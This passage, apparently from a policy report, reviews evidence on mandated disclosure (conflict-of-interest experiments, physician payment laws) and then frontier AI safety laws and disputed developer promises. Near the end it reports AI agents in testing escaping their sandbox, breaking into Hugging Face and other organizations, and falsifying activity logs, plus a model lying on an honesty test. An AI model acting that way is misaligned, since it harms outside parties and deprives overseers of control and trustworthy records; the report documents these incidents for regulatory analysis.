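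The dispute also weakens the case for Fung, Graham and Weil's framework. Of the eight policies they rated in detail, the restaurant grades were one of only two that both customers and companies had built firmly into their decisions. If even this scheme produced no clear health benefit, getting people to notice and use information may not be enough to make them safer. The framework is still useful for finding out why a policy failed.

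### Choosing an audience

The effects below measure different things, so the percentages don't rank the audiences.

| Audience | What reached them | What changed | Who seems to have acted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | The first TRI figures | Companies with the largest price falls later cut reported emissions more than others in their industries | Investors, though other pressure began at the same time |
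| Investors | Mine safety records in financial reports | About 11% fewer citations and injuries | Unclear |
| Water customers | A report in the mail | 30% to 44% fewer violations | Unclear; managers may have acted in advance |
| Workers and local newspapers | Press releases about a nearby violator | 73% fewer violations at the closest workplaces in the same sector | Managers, before any publicity about their own workplaces |
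| Shoppers | Food labels | 6.6% lower calorie intake; 64.3% less trans fat in products | Both shoppers and manufacturers |
| Diners | Hygiene grades from inspectors | Higher inspection scores, but no reliable evidence of less illness | Unclear |

Declarers often seem to have changed their behavior before many people responded to what they published. Regulators should therefore judge a regime by what declarers do, for example by counting the violations inspectors find. If they instead count how many people read the declarations, a successful regime can look like a failure.

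But declarers only act in advance if they expect somebody to respond. OSHA's press releases had no effect where unions were weak, even though newspapers could print the same facts. A designer should be able to name the people who will act on a declaration and say what they can do to the declarer. If they can complain, quit, sell or switch, the information should reach them when they are deciding whether to do so, preferably in a form that shows what has changed. If nobody can do any of these things, publishing the declaration will probably achieve little, and the regime will have to depend on inspections and penalties.

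## Harm from disclosure: the evidence on conflicts of interest

A declaration that nobody acts on usually wastes only the effort of preparing it, but disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm, because the adviser who discloses it may then give worse advice.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing the jar's value. The experimenters shuffled the suggestions every round, so advisers couldn't build a reputation.

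Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and less for larger errors. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so they also wanted accurate guesses. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told about this incentive, while those in the other saw a note about it in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

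The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators became more suspicious, but they subtracted only about $2.67 more than they did without disclosure, so their guesses were $1.33 higher. That rise could be due to chance, and the differences in earnings are of borderline statistical significance. The evidence that disclosure increased estimators' errors is stronger.

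The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, though this was partly luck. Even advisers with no conflict undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. In a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain corrects for this by treating the unconflicted advisers' private estimates as the true values. With this correction, disclosure increases the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

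A second experiment used houses near the university, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds. Conflicted advisers suggested prices averaging about $236,000 when they did not disclose the conflict and $255,000 when they did.

### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners believe them

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. An adviser who expects listeners to discount his advice can exaggerate more to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect they call moral licensing. The coin experiment can't separate these motives, but the difference matters when few people read disclosures. An adviser who only wants to offset the discounting then has no reason to exaggerate more, but one who feels licensed may still do so and mislead people who never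 saw the warning.

Listeners discount advice too little when the adviser has a conflict of interest. To discount it correctly, they would need to know how much the conflict had changed the advice, and they also have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to get an artificially high or low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

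Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that disclosure can reduce trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, if people feel obliged to help the adviser. For example, a patient who learns that his doctor earns a fee for each person she enrolls in a trial may worry that saying no will cost her money.

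### Conflicts that advisers can avoid

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can turn down a conflict of interest, which the advisers in the coin-jar study could not do. Its advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten.

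In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the guess was too high. Disclosure again backfired, with advisers exaggerating by an average of 92 dots when they had to disclose this incentive and 29 when they didn't.

In the second experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest, compared with 33% of those who would have to disclose their choice. With disclosure, average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of correct guesses rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the $10 option gave ethical reasons.

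A third experiment let some advisers choose whether to disclose. Of these, 24% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 39% where nobody disclosed and 16% where everybody had to. But as in Jin and colleagues' experiment, the researchers made nondisclosure easier to notice than it usually is in a market.

The harmful and helpful results are compatible because disclosure affects both the number of conflicted advisers and what each of them does. If advisers without a conflict are accurate on average, then

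average exaggeration = share of advisers with a conflict × average exaggeration by those advisers

When advisers can't avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure can only change how much they exaggerate. In the coin experiment, disclosure roughly doubled how far advisers' suggestions exceeded their own private estimates. When advisers can avoid the conflict, disclosure would have to halve the share who accept it to offset an effect that large. It nearly did so in the second dot experiment, and the advisers who still accepted the conflict didn't exaggerate significantly more than those who accepted it without disclosing it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to feel that disclosure entitles them to exaggerate when they chose the conflict themselves.

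These experiments may make disclosure look better than it is in practice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments favorable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An adviser who knows the exact number of dots and reports a higher one is plainly lying, but a doctor may sincerely believe that the drug whose maker pays her is the best one and see no reason to give up the payments.

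### Peer reviewers and patients

In the laboratory, people at least changed their behavior in response to disclosure. Two field trials found that many readers don't.

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, reported a trial of 1,480 papers submitted to a leading journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, between 2014 and 2018. For each paper, some reviewers, chosen at random, received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and others didn't. All reviewers rated the paper from 1 to 5.

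Reviewers who saw the conflict-of-interest statements gave papers an average rating of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the statements and 2.85 without. The difference of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.26, so the trial rules out anything but a very small drop in ratings. The journal's editors had previously said they would need a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision on a paper.

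Most reviewers remembered seeing the statements and believed they could correct for conflicts, but the journal gave them no guidance on how to do so. A reviewer who learns that a drug company funded a trial might reject the paper, check its methods more closely or ask for another opinion. Of the 221 reviewers asked whether the statement had affected their written comments, 81% said it hadn't at all. The trial covered one journal, where reviewers don't learn authors' names. It also didn't test whether knowing they would have to declare their conflicts had made authors behave better.

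Patients responded in much the same way. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,903 patients with appointments at a large American hospital. Their doctors had each received more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The researchers added a disclosure to randomly selected appointment reminders, and some versions explained the risks or benefits of such payments.

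Patients who received the disclosure knew more about their doctors' payments but were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment. Among the 867 patients who completed a survey, trust in the doctor and the hospital didn't change significantly. Finding another specialist takes time, so a patient might reasonably keep the appointment and ask more questions. The trial didn't measure whether patients got different treatment.

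### Payment laws and prescriptions

Laws that make companies publish their payments to doctors seem to have had more effect, at least in Massachusetts. Since 2009 companies there have had to report every payment of $50 or more to a searchable public database.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used claims from a large health insurer to compare doctors in Massachusetts border counties with doctors just across the state line. Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020) reports that, relative to those neighbors, Massachusetts doctors prescribed 46% to 54% fewer brand-name statins, which lower cholesterol. Brand-name antidepressants fell by 50% to 56% and antipsychotics by 31% to 32%.

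Prescriptions of generic drugs also fell, though by less. Makers of generics don't usually pay doctors, so the researchers suspect doctors became more careful about prescribing any drug. But the fall in generic prescriptions could also mean that something unrelated to the law reduced prescribing in Massachusetts.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, found a smaller effect. They followed 5,730 doctors at academic medical centers in five states, including Massachusetts, for two years before and two years after the law. Their online appendix estimates that it prevented about 249,000 brand-name prescriptions in Massachusetts. The doctors there still wrote about 972,000, so the reduction was

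249,000 ÷ (249,000 + 972,000) ≈ 20%

The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. When Chao and Larkin left out drugs that a doctor rarely prescribed, they estimated a fall of about 18% with one method and about 12% with another.

Most of the fall came from doctors who had prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs. It also began before the state released any data, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused it by reacting to the figures. Some doctors may have changed what they accepted and prescribed to avoid appearing biased. A similar pattern followed a national disclosure law in 2013. New prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by about 7%, most clearly after companies had started recording payments but before anyone could look them up.

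Publishing the national data may have added little. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) tracked payments from 16 brands of diabetes drugs to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Average payments didn't change significantly after the figures went online, and they may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed the most. The study wouldn't have detected any adjustment that doctors and companies made earlier, when recording began.

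Disclosure may not explain all of the results in Massachusetts. The same law required companies to adopt a code of conduct, train their staff and audit their own compliance every year, and it set fines of up to $5,000 per violation. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) compares the Massachusetts law with weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia. It estimates that the Massachusetts law cut travel payments by 44%, while the other three had negligible effects. The evidence is limited because the study matched each state with only one other and used four years of payments from four companies. But the result fits the pattern in accounting, where new reporting rules helped mainly in countries that also strengthened enforcement.

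### The general case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure mandates in general rarely work, because they depend on three groups and each usually fails to do its part. Lawmakers have to work out what people need to know. "Disclosers" have to collect the information and present it clearly. "Disclosees" have to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision, though many struggle with the language or the numbers and would rather have advice than data.

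Shorter forms don't solve the problem, because people receive too many disclosures even if each one is simple. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this accumulation and distinguish it from overload, which occurs when a single disclosure contains too much to absorb. Someone who received 1,000 disclosures a year and needed three minutes for each would spend 50 hours reading them. If one regulator cut its form to a single minute, the reader would save two minutes of those 50 hours.

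They also explain why lawmakers keep using disclosure even though it fails. It costs the government little and provokes less opposition than a ban or a price control, so it is an easy response to a scandal. It can then do harm by taking the place of regulation that would have worked better.

The trials with reviewers and patients support much of this. The reviewers were experts reading a short statement about a subject they considered important, and they still didn't use the information.

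But disclosure can work even when consumers don't read it. Sah and Loewenstein argue that it seems to work best by changing what the declarer does. If a doctor turns down a paid trip because she would have to report it, that protects all her patients, including those who have never heard of the database. Intermediaries can also read disclosures on other people's behalf, as local newspapers do with reports of factory emissions. Journal editors can do the same, since they see enough papers to notice patterns that a single reviewer would miss.

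This reply applies only when the declarer expects somebody to respond and can change what he is declaring. People with conflicts of interest often can't change them. For example, a surgeon who is paid more when he operates still has that incentive after he tells every patient about it.

### When disclosure replaces a remedy

The designer of a regime should therefore ask whether declarers could realistically avoid having a conflict to declare. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and often sold both services to the same company. The SEC responded by requiring disclosure of what each client paid and for which services. Investors who read this could sell their shares, but they couldn't give the company a more independent auditor. Regulators later separated the two businesses, which dealt with the conflict itself.

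Another bad sign is that nobody can say what the recipient of a disclosure should do differently. A journal could test this by asking its reviewers what they would do after reading that a drug's maker had paid for the trial. If their answers vary widely, the journal needs a procedure, such as sending every paper with a serious conflict to an extra expert on methods, as John and colleagues suggest.

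Once the regime is running, the regulator can track what share of declarers report a conflict. If 60% of doctors declare payments in the first year and 60% still do five years later, disclosure probably isn't deterring them from taking payments. A fall is more encouraging, but the regulator should check it against a list like Open Payments, because doctors may have stopped declaring payments they still receive.

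The regulator should also measure whether disclosure changes the advice. American stock analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s and about fifty by the end of the decade. Less than a month before Enron went bankrupt, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy". After such scandals, financial news channels began requiring analysts to disclose their conflicts on air. If the ratio stays near fifty to one once analysts disclose their conflicts, disclosure has not changed the balance of their advice.

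The clearest sign of harm is that people cite disclosure as a reason not to do anything else about a conflict of interest. George Loewenstein, who worked on the peer-review trial, told Carnegie Mellon University that the medical and academic establishments think they have dealt with conflicts by including disclosures. For example, once a surgeon has declared his royalties from a device he invented, a hospital committee might make this mistake by letting him lead a trial of it when it could ask someone else.

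## What frontier AI developers declare and how it has held up

Frontier AI developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and since January 2026 California has required the largest of them to do so. Four legal regimes now matter most, though two don't take effect until 2027. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026. A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier AI law defines as one and requires a developer to report.

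| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| **What developers declare** | A safety framework, a report with each new model, critical safety incidents within 15 days | A safety framework, safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety practices and significant safety incidents | How they assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the Code give the regulator a framework |
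| **Who may check** | The Attorney General, by investigating | A new state oversight office and the Attorney General | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly sales; in extreme cases, recall of the model |
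| **Enforcement so far** | No announced penalty; the state is suing OpenAI, mainly under older laws | None yet | None yet | Questions to developers; formal investigations reportedly in preparation |

### What the laws require

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it adds when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside testers.

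The law mostly lets developers decide what goes in their safety frameworks. It doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which tests to run. A developer can therefore keep its promises vague, but the state can fine it for breaking a specific one.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework could still break the law.

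With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it has to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check what it removed. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

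California doesn't routinely verify any of this. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53's new protections against retaliation cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has been building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

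New York's law began with much higher penalties, but a March 2026 amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and copied California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Unlike California, New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

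Illinois has gone furthest on verification. It requires an annual independent audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. The developer hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The audits can't provide any evidence yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers' framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

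In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Commission can also evaluate models and demand changes. In September 2026, its spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

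The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission still depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations that the EU can't yet verify.

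### Promises, evidence and compliance

Suppose a developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release. We can ask how much the promise commits the company to, whether the company has published evidence of keeping it, and whether the biologists actually tested every model. A company might keep a weak promise, or keep a strong one without publishing evidence. Three scoring exercises have tried to grade developers, and people often cite the results as if they all measured compliance.

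Stelling and colleagues scored the content of 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Many of the low scores came from vague language. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate", and often didn't say who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on committing to look for risks not yet identified. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

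Frontier AI is a young industry, and it may be unfair to expect its documentation to match a nuclear plant's. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies on each criterion. If one company scored 80% on thresholds and 0% on audits, and another scored the reverse, each would average 40%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each would score 80%. For the real frameworks, this combined score was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, even though a company can write down who is in charge without any scientific breakthrough. The median governance score was 20%, and the combined score was 75%.

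Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may do more or less than they commit to in their frameworks. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, but it doesn't require the justification to be sound.

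In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the US government on matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

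The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero here may still have had good security and kept quiet about it so as not to help thieves. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the companies also mostly didn't develop models, so they had little to protect. Scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues accepted companies' own documents as evidence. A company could earn the point by describing a testing program that it had barely carried out.

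The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks. For its July 2026 index, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

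The reviewers relied mostly on public material and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The three failing companies didn't answer it, and they may have failed because they are less careful, or partly because the reviewers knew less about them. Alibaba didn't answer either but avoided an overall fail, so not answering wasn't enough by itself to fail a company. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly, since their customers add safety controls themselves. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and a different panel might have graded more generously.

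| Assessment | What it examined | What a low score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 frameworks | The company promised little | Whether it does more, or less, than it promised |
| Wang and colleagues | Documents published by 16 companies | Little public evidence of promises kept | Whether the company broke its promises |
| Future of Life Institute | Public material on nine companies, plus survey answers | Reviewers had a poor opinion of its safety efforts | Whether weak promises, missing evidence or bad practice explains the grade |

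None of the three measured compliance directly. Doing so would require access to a company's internal records or a second measurement like the backchecks in Gujarat. For now, the best evidence on compliance comes from individual disputes.

### Disputed promises

Most of the known disputes are about whether a promise applied, rather than whether a company faked a result. This fits the pattern in other fields, where declarations are least reliable when the declarer decides what counts. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, publicized all four cases below. It picked them because it thought the companies had behaved badly, so they are not evidence of how often developers keep their promises.

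OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model that the company rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

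OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

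Some outside safety researchers read the framework and didn't find it ambiguous. Even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it, and courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. SB 53, however, has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. If the Attorney General sued and a judge rejected OpenAI's reading, the company's good faith might excuse its statements about its compliance, but not the missing safeguards. The Attorney General's office wouldn't tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

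**Gemini 3 Deep Think.** *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) gives the Midas Project's account of this case and the next two. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

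A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The company later said it had also done more safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

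The test scores don't show which model was underneath, because a model can score higher just by reasoning for longer. That doesn't affect Google's promise, which depends on how much performance improved. If Google did the extra evaluations before launch, it may well have kept its promise, but outsiders can't tell because it didn't show them the results. The same dispute could arise under SB 53. A developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, and its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

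**xAI's honesty threshold.** In August 2025, xAI published an unusually clear rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it chats.

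xAI released the model before SB 53 took effect, so the law couldn't apply. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just inside the limit. One such score proves nothing, though a regulator with many of them could look for the bunching just below the limit that gave away Gujarat's auditors.

This was the easiest of the four promises to check because it specified a test and a number. Critics who compare frameworks should consider that the company with the most visible lapses may simply have made the clearest promises.

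**Anthropic's two frameworks.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its models became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic supported SB 53, but shortly before it took effect, the company published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Gallagher says this document defines risk levels without tying them to binding safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause.

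Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to *TIME* by saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His colleague Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had put the company under great pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

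Nobody has shown that Anthropic broke the law by doing this. SB 53 lets developers write a modest framework and revise it later. Its ban on misleading statements also applies to the voluntary policy, because the ban covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore break the law by lying about its policy, though probably not by weakening it.

The pressure Karnofsky described resembles the pressure on a plant that faces a large fine for a leak. Removing the commitment to pause weakens that pressure, but also removes much of the protection the threshold was supposed to provide. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

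### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

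On August 10 an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that this event "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported, although it looks like the sort of event that a frontier AI law should make a developer report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
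|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No; the damage was nowhere near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of injuries |
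| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception | Arguable |

The last of these is the hardest to rule out. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure how well its models could hack. An outside investigation found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving the developer. On this reading, the answer depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which reasonable people could disagree about.

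California's officials could consider the question only because the incident was already public. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack and OpenAI had privately decided that it fell below the threshold, the state would have received no report, and nobody outside OpenAI could have questioned the decision. Even a reported incident might stay hidden from the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. The state will publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

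What the public learned therefore depended on what the companies chose to reveal. The headline of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) suggests how much their early accounts differed. OpenAI later gave access to two groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, which published a report in late August.

OpenAI set limits on what the two groups could examine. The groups looked at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Their report could therefore be accurate without showing what OpenAI knew before the attack, or when. But OpenAI didn't have to allow an outside review, and without its cooperation the public would know even less.

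Over the following weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing, and Meta disclosed an incident too. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during testing. OpenAI itself has called for a stronger SB 53.

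GovAI also notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. It is disputed whether OpenAI had to do so, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the EU's reporting rules.

The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered weren't sufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's newsletter reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

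In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter suggested a way around the research exemption: the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly.

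California also acted without an incident report. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company. The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

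The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

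The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair-competition case can rest on violations of other laws. But the state's first big lawsuit over a frontier AI incident doesn't depend on the reporting duty that legislators wrote for such incidents. The case may also reveal what the voluntary investigation left out, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over records from May and June.

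### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City began enforcing an AI disclosure law in July 2023, three years before the Hugging Face incident. Employers in the city that use software to score or screen job applicants must have it independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants that they use the software. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and this law, too, leaves the company to decide whether it applies.

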